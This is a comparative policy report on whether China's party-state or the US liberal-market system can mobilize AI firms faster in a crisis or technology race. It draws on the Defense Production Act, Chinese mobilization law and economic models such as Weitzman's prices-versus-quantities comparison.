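# Can Authoritarian or Liberal-Market States Mobilize AI Firms Faster in a Crisis or Race?

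## What it means to mobilize an AI firm, and which powers each state has

A government mobilizes firms when it redirects their people, equipment and products to a public goal through orders, contracts, subsidies or pressure. Governments have done this to car makers in wartime and to mask makers in a pandemic. Private companies build most of the strongest AI models, so a government that wants to use AI against a sudden threat, or to stay ahead of a rival, has to work through them. This report compares how fast two kinds of state can do that. In a party-state, such as China, one ruling party directs the government and courts and has standing channels into firms. A liberal-market state, such as the United States, has competitive elections, independent courts and mostly private firms that may refuse or sue the government.

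One answer is that command is faster, because a ruling party can settle a priority in one meeting and tell firms the same week, with no legislature to persuade and no judge likely to block it. In *Organizing Power*, a chapter on how the two countries join civilian industry to defence, Kunce and Kania describe the Chinese model as central direction and compulsory alignment, with some incentives for initiative from below. They accept that this kind of integration tends to be fast.

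They also think it gets its speed by suppressing transparency, pluralism and feedback. The second answer builds on this point and holds that markets and open information are faster, at least if speed is measured by the time until something works. Subordinates who fear punishment or seek reward report falsely or late (information distortion), officials hold back until someone senior has committed, and firms that wait for instructions try fewer things. Kunce and Kania's main example is Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, which relied on voluntary participation and parallel experiments.

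On the third view, regime type matters less than the kind of task and state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out decisions. Kunce and Kania do not argue for this view, but their history lends it some support. They say the United States organized industry well in the Second World War and again after Sputnik, when leaders aligned institutions and incentives, and that falling public trust now makes this harder. The country was a liberal-market state throughout, so regime type cannot explain the difference.

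Neither China nor the US fits its label cleanly. China's AI firms are mostly private and compete fiercely. The US government also coerces firms. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with a compulsory order. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention.

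### Crises, races and the four delays

Here, a crisis is an emergency lasting weeks to months in which what people need is largely known, such as a shortage of hospital ventilators. A race is a rivalry lasting years in which nobody knows the best technical path in advance. For example, a government that wants the first AI system able to run a research laboratory by itself has to bet on designs. Putting all its firms onto one design saves time only if that design is right.

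An order to stop requires a firm to cease something, such as a sale, a stock-market listing or a model release, while an order to produce requires it to make or build something it otherwise would not. A firm can obey an order to stop by doing nothing, and officials can usually check from outside whether it has. An order to produce depends on the firm's knowledge and effort, and a reluctant firm can work slowly without openly disobeying. Quick obedience to orders to stop is therefore weak evidence that firms would obey orders to produce as quickly.

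Between a threat and a working response lie four delays. The government takes time to recognize the threat and then to decide; firms take time to comply and then to deliver something that works. Suppose a hostile intelligence service starts using an AI model to find flaws in the software that runs electricity grids, and the government of the country under attack wants a domestic AI firm to supply a model that finds and repairs those flaws first. The numbers here are invented, to show the arithmetic:

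- **Recognition:** a utility's engineers notice odd faults, and their warning takes 20 days to reach a minister who can act.
- **Decision:** agencies argue for 10 days over who pays and under which law.
- **Compliance:** the firm objects to the terms and goes to court, and 30 days pass before it starts work.
- **Delivery:** adapting the model, testing it and installing it at several hundred utilities takes another 40 days.

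The total is 100 days. A government whose firms comply within two days would finish in 72. If frightened grid managers in that second country withhold the warning for four extra weeks, it also finishes on day 100. The power to command mainly shortens the compliance delay, but in this example delivery takes longer than compliance.

### What a government might want from an AI firm

*A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker 2021), a policy brief by a former chief judge of the US military's appeals court, lists hardware, data, talent, algorithms and computing capacity as the inputs AI development depends on. A government in a hurry would want some of these inputs, or control over the finished model. Some of these demands have a quick version and a slow one. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

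| Demand | Days to weeks | Months to years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models) | Moving existing chips from commercial to government work | New data centres, often a year or more; new chip factories, several years |
| Researchers | Reassigning a firm's own staff; borrowing volunteers | Training new specialists |
| Access to a model | An account, or a place at the front of the queue | Rarely needed, except for new secure facilities |
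| A changed product | Dropping limits on use; light retraining | Training a new model from scratch |
| A halted release | Same day, if the firm runs the model on its own computers | No slow version |

The last row has an exception. Once a firm has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) for anyone to download, no order can get them back.

The gap between the two columns is widest for compute. Builders can sometimes beat the usual times. In 2024, xAI had its first large cluster in Memphis running in about four months, partly because it moved into an existing factory building. But a government can order new chips only from factories that exist, and Baker noted in 2021 that a single Dutch company made all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that etch the most advanced chips. Neither the American nor the Chinese government could remove that constraint by commanding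 its own firms.

Researchers are difficult to mobilize in another way, because an official can quickly move a team to a new project but can't order it to have good ideas. Hiring researchers directly is also expensive. Baker calculated that a special US hiring power allowed salaries of up to $207,000 a year at 2019 rates, when a new computer-science PhD could make as much as $600,000 at a leading technology company.

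### American powers

The main American statute is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to fill government orders first, fund production capacity, and permit cooperation between competitors. Its drafters had steel and tanks in mind. Three of its seven original titles remain in force.

**Title I** covers priorities and allocations. The president may require a firm to accept government orders and perform them ahead of all others, and may "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. The Defense Department uses the priority power routinely, for about 300,000 orders a year according to Baker. DX-rated orders take priority over DO-rated ones, and both take priority over commercial work. A contractor can pass the rating on to its suppliers, so if an AI firm received a rated order for computing time, the rating could in principle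 extend to the cloud company that rents it chips. The text exempts employment contracts, so a president can use Title I to claim a firm's chips but not to draft its researchers.

The allocation power is much less familiar. Baker found almost no use of it after the Korean War, so firms and courts have little idea of its limits. It is also unclear whether the government can demand something a firm does not already make, and this question matters more for AI. Baker thinks the statute can be read either way. The emergency-management agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the government can, while a Commerce Department regulation lets firms reject orders for "an item not supplied".

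Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, applies this to AI models. The government's power to demand priority access to the product that every customer gets is well established. Its power to demand the same model without the maker's contractual limits on use is contested, because the firm can argue that the limits are part of the product. The government's case is weakest for forced retraining to strip out safeguards, which looks most like a demand for a new product. Its legal case therefore weakens as the engineering work it demands takes longer. Refusing risks criminal penalties, and Rozenshtein expects a firm would instead comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days. He also thinks a credible threat may be enough to secure compliance without any ruling.

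**Title III** funds capacity that industry would not otherwise build in time, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal 2020, $10 billion of it in a single pandemic law, and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million for one industrial shortfall ordinarily need an act of Congress, though a president can waive this requirement in an emergency. A leading AI data centre costs billions, so Title III could help with a bottleneck, a component or a specialized dataset, but at anything like its usual scale it could not pay for a national build-up of compute.

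**Title VII** contains the powers relevant to the recognition delay. Section 705 lets officials survey an industry and enforce the survey with subpoenas. The Biden administration used Title VII to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests, under an order the government has since rescinded. Baker suggests that industry surveys could warn of a coming breakthrough, and notes that the Commerce Department had published no assessment of American AI since 1994. Title VII also allows voluntary agreements between companies, a pool of executives on call for government service, and review of foreign investment. President Trump's memorandum of 11 June 2026, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, uses the wording of the finding required before a voluntary agreement.

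Are these powers in force? As of 5 December 2026 they are, with six days to run. The recent history is untidy:

- Most of the authorities expired on 30 September 2025, as the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* told government contractors at the time.
- In November 2025 Congress revived them until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.
- The annual defence act of December 2025 carried them to 30 September 2026, as a later note from the Congressional Research Service (2026) records.
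- A stopgap funding law then moved the date to 11 December 2026. The Congressional Record (2026) prints the clause, and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported the signing in early September.

The government has kept using the law in the meantime. In October, the US Department of Energy set out plans to provide up to $150 million in Title III money for refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). But as of 30 November, Congress had still not passed a successor to the stopgap (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). A new stopgap would keep the DPA in force only if lawmakers included another extension. A few sections, including the one on foreign investment, never expire.

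A House bill, H.R. 7688, would settle the matter until 2031. It left committee on a vote of 41 to 0, but in August the Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate. The bill would also limit Title I's priority power to declared emergencies and disasters. That limit suits a crisis better than a race, but it may restrict the power less than it seems to, because a president can declare a national emergency alone.

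Export controls and contracts lie outside the DPA. Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a firm sells listed chips, software or technology abroad, so they are mainly useful for stopping sales. They can take effect very quickly, as in August 2022, when officials told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence, effective at once, to ship its best AI chips to China. To get something made, the government ordinarily uses contracts. These require no compulsion if the firm is willing, but the government can sign only for what Congress has funded. The stopgap that extended the DPA also bars the Defense Department from using the money it provides to start projects that had no funding in fiscal 2026. For an AI programme nobody foresaw a year ago, that rule could delay the government's decision more than any lawsuit would delay a firm's compliance.

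### Chinese powers

China's nearest counterpart to Title I is the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010. The standing committee of the national legislature decides on a general or partial mobilization, and the president declares it. The Library of Congress (2010) reports that a mobilization committee can then issue directives to businesses, but its account relies on New Tang Dynasty Television, a broadcaster hostile to the Chinese Communist Party. Chinascope lists special measures that include taking control of telecommunications, information networks and energy. The separate National Defense Law obliges every enterprise to prepare for mobilization in peacetime and to carry out its tasks once the state orders it, and also lets the state requisition equipment and premises (*Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense*, China Daily's English version, 2020).

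China's legislators revised the defense mobilization law on 28 August 2026, effective 1 October. They added expropriation to the existing power of requisition, according to Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*. They also added a clause on applying "advanced technologies" and building mobilization capabilities in "emerging fields", as quoted in China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). The clause does not name AI, but its wording is plainly broad enough to include it.

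How much this changes for an AI firm is hard to judge. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) argues that a new article on data removes any meaningful legal barrier between companies' data and the military. Datenna sells research on Chinese companies to worried clients, so it may have an interest in stressing the risk. In the April draft, reproduced in NPC Observer's *National Defense Mobilization Law Draft Revision* (2026), that article is one sentence about setting up a data service system suited to mobilization. The draft also told officials to keep confidential any trade secrets they learn. Datenna's account of which sectors must train and prepare in peacetime is better supported, and those sectors include telecommunications and network security.

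China can use the strongest of these powers only after a mobilization decision, whereas an American official can issue a priority order without one. Datenna reports that a threat to China's "development interests" can justify mobilization, so a technology race might legally qualify, but declaring mobilization would be a drastic way to obtain computing time. The party and government have four other channels that don't require it.

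China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with law. The state could use it to obtain a firm's data or its engineers' help, but it is not meant for directing factories or data centres.

Party committees are a more general means of influence. The party's constitution requires a party organization in any workplace with at least three full party members, and company law requires firms to provide the conditions for it to operate. In a private company, the committee usually has no formal vote on business decisions, but its members hear about plans early and can pass on what the party leadership wants. This may reduce the time needed for both recognition and compliance, provided the members report honestly.

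State bodies also buy small stakes, often around one per cent, that carry special rights. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought such a stake in a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. A director can object to a decision before the firm makes it, so this tool is better suited to blocking a project than to getting one built.

China uses state investment funds to support delivery. They are part of what Chinese leaders call the new whole-of-nation system, a policy of concentrating state and private resources on chosen technologies under central party leadership. The third phase of the national chip fund, set up in 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan (roughly $47 billion). A dedicated AI fund of about 60 billion yuan followed in early 2025. These sums are much larger than ordinary Title III awards, but a chip factory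 still takes years to build and longer to run well.

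## Economic models of orders and contracts

Authoritarian and liberal-market states can both order firms to act or pay them to. Economists have long argued over whether orders or payments work better, and much of the argument is about what officials know compared with what firms know.

### Knowledge that stays inside firms

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no central authority can gather the facts it would need to direct production well. He meant local facts rather than scientific ones, such as an idle machine, a worker whose skill would be more useful elsewhere, or a half-empty ship. Someone on the spot knows these facts but may never have written them down, and the details are lost when they are combined into statistics for a ministry. Hayek thought the economic problem was mainly one of adapting rapidly to changes in such local circumstances, so he wanted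 the people who see the changes first to make the decisions. Those people can learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy from prices. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and thousands of users economize without an order and mostly without knowing the cause.

In an AI firm, this knowledge includes why a training run failed, which cluster has spare chips this week, and which engineer can restart a stalled job. An official who requisitioned 10,000 chips could easily interrupt an important run and leave idle chips untouched. Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, but he added that somebody still has to choose them.

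AI may weaken this argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a headquarters and two local managers. As long as the managers cannot pass on their local knowledge, they should control the equipment, which is consistent with Hayek's view. Once software can record and transfer that knowledge, central control does better if λ > 1 + 3α, where λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α is the share of that value the manager could produce without headquarters. If α is 0.5, joint direction has to make effort more than 2.5 times as valuable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that local decisions may still work better in times of turbulence and innovation, which describes most crises and races. Their model also addresses whether knowledge can be transferred, but not whether its owner is willing to share it.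 A firm that could send its training logs to a ministry in minutes could still leave some out.

Several economists of the 1940s and 1950s argued, against Hayek, that government authority moves capital and labour faster than markets do. Chirat and Clerc (2025) review their case in *A “Climate War Economy”?*. In a war, incomes rise and people spend more on civilian goods, which raises the prices of those goods and keeps firms in civilian work when the government wants them to leave it. Something similar could happen with AI chips in a commercial boom, when a government relying on price alone would have to outbid banks and advertisers for computing time. One of these economists, John Kenneth Galbraith, had run American price controls, so he was partly defending his own work.

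### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) uses algebra to compare ordering a quantity with setting a price. Suppose a government wants computing time to scan the software of its electricity grid. It can order a fixed quantity, or it can announce a price per unit and buy whatever firms supply. If officials knew all the costs and benefits, the choice would not matter, because they could find the price that produces any given quantity. Weitzman's comparison depends on officials being unsure about cost. Even a firm's engineers cannot say exactly what a new level of output will cost, and officials know less than the engineers. Officials must still set a quantity or a price, and keep it until they can revise it.

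The model uses these symbols:

- q is the quantity produced, B(q) is its benefit and C(q) is its cost, both in money.
- B″ is the rate at which the benefit of one more unit changes as output grows. It is negative, because each extra unit is worth less than the last. The further below zero it is, the faster that value falls.
- C″ is the rate at which the cost of one more unit rises as output grows. It is positive.
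- σ² is the average squared error in the government's estimate of what one more unit costs.
- Δ is the comparative advantage of prices over quantities. It equals the expected benefit minus cost under the best price, less the same figure under the best order.

Weitzman's result, which holds for small errors around the planned output, is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Officials do better with a price if Δ is positive and with an order if it is negative. An order fixes output at the chosen quantity, whatever it turns out to cost, while a price lets the firm adjust. If one more unit costs *a* dollars more than officials expected, the firm cuts output by *a*/C″, which brings its marginal cost back down to the price. Firms therefore make less when production is expensive and more when it is cheap, which saves σ²/(2C″) on average. But output then varies around the target, and this reduces the average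 benefit because a shortfall does more harm than an equal surplus does good. The negative term σ²B″/(2C″²) measures this loss. Adding the two terms gives Δ.

With C″ = 1 and σ² = 1, two values of B″ give opposite answers:

| Case | B″ | Effect of uneven output | Saving on cost | Δ | Better instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage | −4 | −2 | +0.5 | −1.5 | Order |
| Search | −0.25 | −0.125 | +0.5 | +0.375 | Price |

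The case where a shortage would be disastrous resembles a crisis. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply aircraft wastes money, because some could spare a plane more cheaply than others. He still prefers the order, since too few planes would mean disaster and extra ones would be useless. The same reasoning applies to specialized industrial parts in the short run, because when a factory runs out of one kind of ball bearing, the machines and materials that depend on it stand idle.

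The search case resembles a long contest among technologies. A government that planned for 40 prototypes of new chip designs would do almost as well with 38. Weitzman expects benefits to flatten in the long run, as people find substitutes or import what they lack. Letting firms cut back on whatever proves expensive then makes sense. The comparison is loose, however, because Weitzman's planners know which product they want and are unsure what it will cost, whereas in a race nobody may know what the right product is.

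A race can also contain a threshold. Weitzman's examples of goods with sharply curved benefits include a level of defence just high enough to neutralize an opponent's offence. If a rival's AI can break into any network defended below a certain standard, the defender is in the shortage case, even after years of preparation.

In the model, greater uncertainty about cost increases the loss from making the wrong choice but does not change which choice is wrong. Tripling σ², for example, changes the two results to −4.5 and +1.125. AI's unpredictability therefore does not by itself imply that markets would handle it better.

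The formula treats surprises about cost and surprises about benefit as unrelated, but in a crisis they may well come together, which could reverse the results. An attack on the grid makes scanning more valuable and security engineers scarcer in the same week, and a firm facing a fixed price would cut back just when the country needs it most. With the correction Weitzman gives in a footnote, the order becomes better than the price in the search case once the covariance (the average product of the two surprises) exceeds 0.375.

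Having more firms, however, favours a price over an order. When many firms make the same thing and their costs vary independently, a price shifts work towards the cheaper producers, and the swings in each firm's output partly cancel out. Under Weitzman's extended formula, the price is better in the shortage case once there are more than four such firms. Leading AI developers' costs are less independent, since they rely on the same few makers of chips and memory. With five firms and a correlation of 0.8 between their costs, Δ is about −1.2, so the order is still clearly better.

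A government can also combine the two methods by fixing the total by command and letting a market divide it up, as Weitzman mentions. For example, an official could require a million chip-hours from the industry and let firms pay one another to take on shares. *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman 2018) surveys later extensions of the model to curved marginal costs, correlated surprises and investment, and finds that quantities are generally still better when the marginal benefit curve is steep, and prices when it is flat.

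The model ranks two instruments, and either kind of state can use both. The United States issues rated orders under the Defense Production Act, and Chinese agencies buy from competing suppliers. Weitzman observed that private companies almost never run their own divisions through internal prices, and he used both General Motors and Soviet industry as examples of organizations that must balance their supplies of parts. This somewhat supports the view that the task matters more than the regime. A regime would have an advantage only if it used one of the instruments better, for instance by basing its orders on accurate information.

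### What false reports do to an order

The formula assumes that officials' errors about cost average out to zero, but false reports can push them all in one direction. The following illustration is not from Weitzman. Suppose that false reports move the order e units away from the best quantity, and that the government could avoid this error by using bidding to find a price. The false reports then cause a loss of (C″ − B″)e²/2. In the shortage case the loss is 2.5e², which exceeds the order's advantage of 1.5 once e is above about 0.77.

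In this example, a price would typically miss the target by one unit. If lies move the order by about three-quarters of a unit, the order does no better than the price. A more severe shortage raises this limit only slightly. With B″ at −20, the order outperforms the price until e reaches about 0.95. The limit never passes 1, because a shortfall does the same damage whether a price or a lie caused it.

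The assumption about bidding favors prices. Weitzman pointed out that officials need the same information to set the right price as the right quantity, and that firms have a motive to mislead them either way. Competitive bidding avoids this problem only if there is real competition, and a government that needs a frontier AI model may find just two or three bidders.

### Why firms must trust the state

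The discussion so far concerns products that firms can already make. A government would often prefer firms to build capacity before an emergency, but they must believe its promises to do so. Suppose a secure data centre costs $100 million to build, and the government promises to pay $600 million for its use in a crisis that has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If the firm trusts the promise, its expected revenue is $120 million, so it builds. If it sees only an 80 per cent chance of being paid, expected revenue falls to $96 million, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't build. Economists call this a commitment problem because the government gains from making the promise but also gains from breaking it once the firm has spent its money.

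A state can break such a promise without refusing to pay. During the pandemic, Italy capped the price of a mask at 50 cents. According to Monjoie (2022), this removed the incentive to convert factories or raise output. Italy's elections and independent courts did not protect the gains that firms had hoped for. Planned economies had a related problem, known as the ratchet effect. When planners learned that a factory could produce more, they raised its target, so managers hid how much they could produce. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) traces this to the planner's inability to promise that the terms will stay the same. An AI firm that expected its best model to attract a compulsory order would have a similar reason to keep quiet about the model.

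A state's promises are usually considered more believable when others can hold it to them. Klibanoff and Poitevin compare a central authority that in effect holds all the property rights with separate legal entities that hold their own. Parties with legal rights can bargain and enforce the result, while an authority that holds every right can go back on any agreement. On this reasoning, independent courts help a liberal-market state mobilize firms, even though they also let firms resist orders. But courts protect only what is in the contract, so an American firm can sue over an unpaid bill but cannot make Congress fund next year's purchases.

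Defenders of the party-state can reply that firms need less trust if the money comes first. A state bank can lend cheaply before construction starts, and state-owned companies can guarantee demand by agreeing to buy the output. A party that expects to govern for decades also has a reputation to protect, whereas an American president's priorities may last four years. But governments everywhere can guarantee demand through an advance market commitment, which *The Body Politic Has Private Parts* describes as a promise to buy a set amount of a good at a set price from anyone who can supply it. Donors have used such commitments for vaccines.

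Cheap credit is the stronger part of the reply, but it creates a commitment problem, because a state that finds it easy to start projects may find it hard to stop them. Maskin and Xu explain this with a model by Dewatripont and Maskin. In an invented example, every project needs $1 billion a year. Good projects finish in one year, while bad ones take two and return $1.5 billion in total, less than the $2 billion they cost, so nobody would knowingly start one. But when a state bank discovers after a year that it has funded a bad project, it has already spent the first billion, and lending a second will bring in $1.5 billion. The bank therefore keeps lending, and managers with bad projects, who can foresee this, apply for money.

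With two separate banks, the first would have to share the return with the second, so it would supervise the project less carefully. The second bank could then expect a smaller return and might well refuse to lend. Managers with bad projects therefore don't apply. Economists call the state bank's difficulty a soft budget constraint.

A state that cannot stop bad projects has to screen them before they begin, which is hardest when nobody can identify the good ones in advance. Maskin and Xu argue that screening worked fairly well in Soviet aerospace, where engineers understood the physics from the outset, and badly in computing, where the science was new. Qian and Xu (1992) add in *Innovation and Financial Constraints* that screening delays innovation and rejects some promising ideas, and that centralized economies start fewer research projects in parallel. In a race, such a state would therefore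 try fewer designs at once and be less likely to include the right one.

China differs from the single bank in this model. Maskin and Xu report that it had passed much financial authority to local governments, whose limited budgets and competition for investment made bailouts harder. *The pitfalls of a centralized bureaucracy* (Xu, 2019) describes China's solution to its incentive problems as partial and transitory. Liberal-market states bail out firms too, as the United States did with its savings banks. The whole problem is narrower for AI than it was for tanks or vaccines, because commercial customers already pay for chips and data centres. Firms need a government's promise mainly for things only a government would buy, such as secure facilities or a model built for military use.

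### Leaving out the clock

Weitzman's model compares results after firms have adjusted, so an order that firms fulfil in a week counts the same as one they fulfil in a year. It leaves out the time a government needs to recognize a threat, because its planners have already gathered what information they can. Its firms don't sue or stall. The model also omits quality, although a government that wants an AI system to repair its power grid cares more about whether the system works than about how much it gets.

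The model also doesn't cover who should receive a scarce product, which Weitzman addressed in a separate paper, *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective...?* (1974). Equal rations meet real needs better when people need similar amounts but have very unequal incomes, and prices do better when needs vary widely but incomes are similar. Users of computing time differ widely in both needs and budgets, so it is unclear which would work better for chips.

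Other economists have included time in their models, and they disagree about whether it favours central planning or independent firms. Bolton and Farrell (1990), in *Decentralization, Duplication, and Delay*, found that independent firms are good at finding low-cost solutions but lose time or duplicate work, since each may wait to see whether another will act, or several may act at once. They conclude that decentralization is the wrong choice for urgent problems in which private information matters little. A planner who knows nothing about two firms' costs can still pick one immediately. If each firm is equally likely to be low-cost or high-cost, a random pick misses an available low-cost firm only a quarter of the time.

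Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2008) reach a different conclusion about deadlines. When time is short, firms cannot tell the centre everything they know, so it is better to leave production decisions to them. Alonso (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, finds that a greater need for coordination makes divisions' reports to headquarters less informative, so decentralization can work better even where coordination is extremely important. Which result applies seems to depend on how much the firms know that officials don't. If any of three AI firms could repair the grid software, a government would save time by ordering one of them to start at once. But if only the firms can tell whose model is good enough, the government could pick the wrong one.

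## How decisions and bad news travel in each kind of state

A government needs accurate reports to reach someone who can act on them if it is to pick the right firm or quickly find out that it picked the wrong one. Stasavage (2020), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats*, argued that autocracies and democracies tend to fail at different points. Central power lets a ruler act decisively, but it also lets officials hide a problem, as they did in Wuhan in the early weeks of COVID-19. Open government makes a threat hard to hide, but the response can be slow because many people share power in a democracy.

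An autocracy risks recognizing a threat late, but it then saves time on deciding and securing compliance. A democracy recognizes the threat sooner but takes longer to decide. Delivery, the fourth delay, depends more on state capacity than on regime type, and Stasavage expects swift action only from autocracies that have that capacity. An autocracy without it could suppress the news and then be unable to solve the problem.

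Much of the evidence is historical. When drought struck the Yangtze valley in 1012, the Chinese emperor obtained 30,000 bushels of drought-resistant rice seed and sent it to the stricken areas, along with officials to teach farmers how to grow it. But in 862 an earlier emperor kept taking food from two starving provinces to supply his armies. Edward II of England, who ruled with a parliament, could not ignore the famine of 1315, yet grain merchants seem to have done largely as they pleased. Edward had only a few dozen officials under his direct command, so his failure may reflect a lack of state capacity more than the drawbacks of sharing power.

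The Dutch Republic is a better test because it was richer than England when they fought at sea in the 1650s. Its towns and provinces could refuse to pay for ships. Its assembly did not approve the money for a stronger fleet until January 1654, months after a defeat that Stasavage thinks such a fleet would have prevented.

### Why subordinates hide bad news

Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, pointed out that dictators cannot know whether people really admire them. The Roman emperor Nero was proud of his lyre playing, and Greek cities sent him all their prizes for it. Nero concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen. The dilemma is that the more a ruler frightens people, the less he learns from what they say and the more reason he has to feel insecure.

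Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, turned this into a model. Let p be the chance that a ruler is popular, before anyone has looked for evidence. Let q be the chance that citizens publicly support him when he is in fact unpopular, which rises with repression. Once citizens have shown support, the chance that the ruler really is popular is

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

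If p is 0.4 and q is 0.1, public support raises the chance from 40 to 87 per cent. If q is 0.9, it raises the chance only to 43 per cent, so the ruler learns almost nothing.

Only some dictators in the model face the dilemma. Under a mild regime, the ruler can mostly believe what he hears. Under a very harsh one, he can ignore it and send out the security forces every time, because they are already on the payroll and using them costs little. Rulers between these extremes are in danger because they may gamble that the support is real. Romania's Nicolae Ceauşescu addressed a crowd in late 1989, was jeered, and was dead within four days.

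The same formula could describe a state technology project, if p is the chance that the project is on schedule and q the chance that its managers report success when it is not. But the harsh ruler's solution of putting police on the streets as a precaution has no equivalent here, because a government can't cheaply build a second chip factory in case the reports from the first are false.

Egorov and Sonin's work on dictators and their ministers explains why a ruler may not want better advisers, even to solve this problem. An able adviser can judge which plots against the ruler would succeed, which makes him more dangerous than a mediocre one. The more a ruler fears losing power, the more ability he will give up for loyalty. Their later model, in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, adds a feedback loop. Repression makes the ruler safer for now but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he puts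 even more weight on loyalty, and bad decisions become more likely. This reasoning applies best to people close enough to the ruler to overthrow him. The head of a chip programme rarely is, so a party-state may still choose able people for such jobs.

Fear of punishment can distort reports even from people who could never threaten the ruler. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 chips in a state computing centre do not work. The news passes through five levels of officials, and officials at each level report a quarter fewer faults than they heard about. The minister is then told of only 949 faults, and believes that about 9 per cent of the chips are faulty when 40 per cent are. If officials at each level also hold the report for four days, hoping to repair something first, it reaches the minister 20 days later.

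The minister can't easily work backwards from the final report to the true number of faults, because that requires knowing how much each level removed. A final report of 949 could mean 4,000 faults, or about 1,600 if each level had removed only a tenth. Managers in private firms also like to please their superiors. But in a liberal-market state, a journalist, a customer or a rival firm can more easily take bad news straight to the top.

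### How many people have to agree

In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) compares political systems by their veto players, the people or bodies who must agree before policy can change. American legislation ordinarily needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. Each accepts a proposal only if they prefer it to the existing policy.

The number of veto players matters less than how far apart their preferences are. Suppose the government reserves 10 per cent of the country's AI chips for public use, and the president wants 40 per cent. The president would accept anything between 10 and 70, since 70 is as far from 40 as 10 is. A Senate that wants 25 per cent would accept up to 40, and a House that wants 15 would accept up to 20. Together they can agree on no more than 20 per cent. A fourth veto player who wanted 5 per cent would block any increase, but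 one who wanted 30 would make no difference, because that player would accept any increase the House would accept.

When the Chinese leadership cares about an issue, it is in effect the only actor that can block a decision. An American president can come close to this by using an existing law. A priority order under the Defense Production Act needs no vote in Congress, although extending the Act does. In January 2026, the Pentagon did not wait for a new law before requiring the deployment of the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release (Enow, *The 30-Day problem*).

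Tsebelis explains how far policy can move, not how long a decision takes. Three veto players who all want an emergency law could pass it in an afternoon. The basic count leaves out courts, though a judge who suspends an order has much the same effect as another veto player. Veto players can also ease the commitment problem, since they make it harder for a government to change the rules after a firm has built.

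### False figures and an ignored famine

Autocracies appear to report less accurate economic data than democracies. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of night-time light, which governments can hardly fake, for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more economic growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that they overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so that true growth of 2 per cent becomes 2.7 per cent in the official figures. The gap is larger where governments have more reason to exaggerate or face weaker checks, which makes deliberate manipulation a plausible explanation.

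This is good evidence of false public statistics but weaker evidence that rulers are deceived, since a government may publish one number and use another. Annual growth figures also don't show how long a warning takes to reach a minister.

China's famine of 1959–61, which killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, gives more direct evidence about what happens inside the state. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, studied 19 provinces. They estimated harvests from weather, soil and other data unlikely to have been manipulated, because officials had falsified the harvest figures. They found that the countryside kept, on average, almost three times the calories needed to prevent mass death. Yet more people died in the provinces that grew more food per head.

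Their explanation is the way the state collected grain. The government fixed each region's quota in advance, using harvest figures that were often two or more years old, and did not adjust it when a harvest failed. Their example has two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food:

| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
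| Poor harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Taken or supplied by the state | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left after a normal harvest | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left after a poor harvest | 94 | 107 | 134 |

After a poor harvest, the more productive region starves, although an equal division would give everyone 112 tons. Meng and colleagues calculate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths.

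The rigid quotas were partly a defence against lying. Some local leaders understated their harvests to keep grain, and others overstated them to win promotion. A quota that did not depend on that year's reports gave them less reason to lie, but it also meant that an honest report of a bad harvest had no effect. False reporting can therefore do damage even when a particular report is true, because the people at the top no longer rely on reports.

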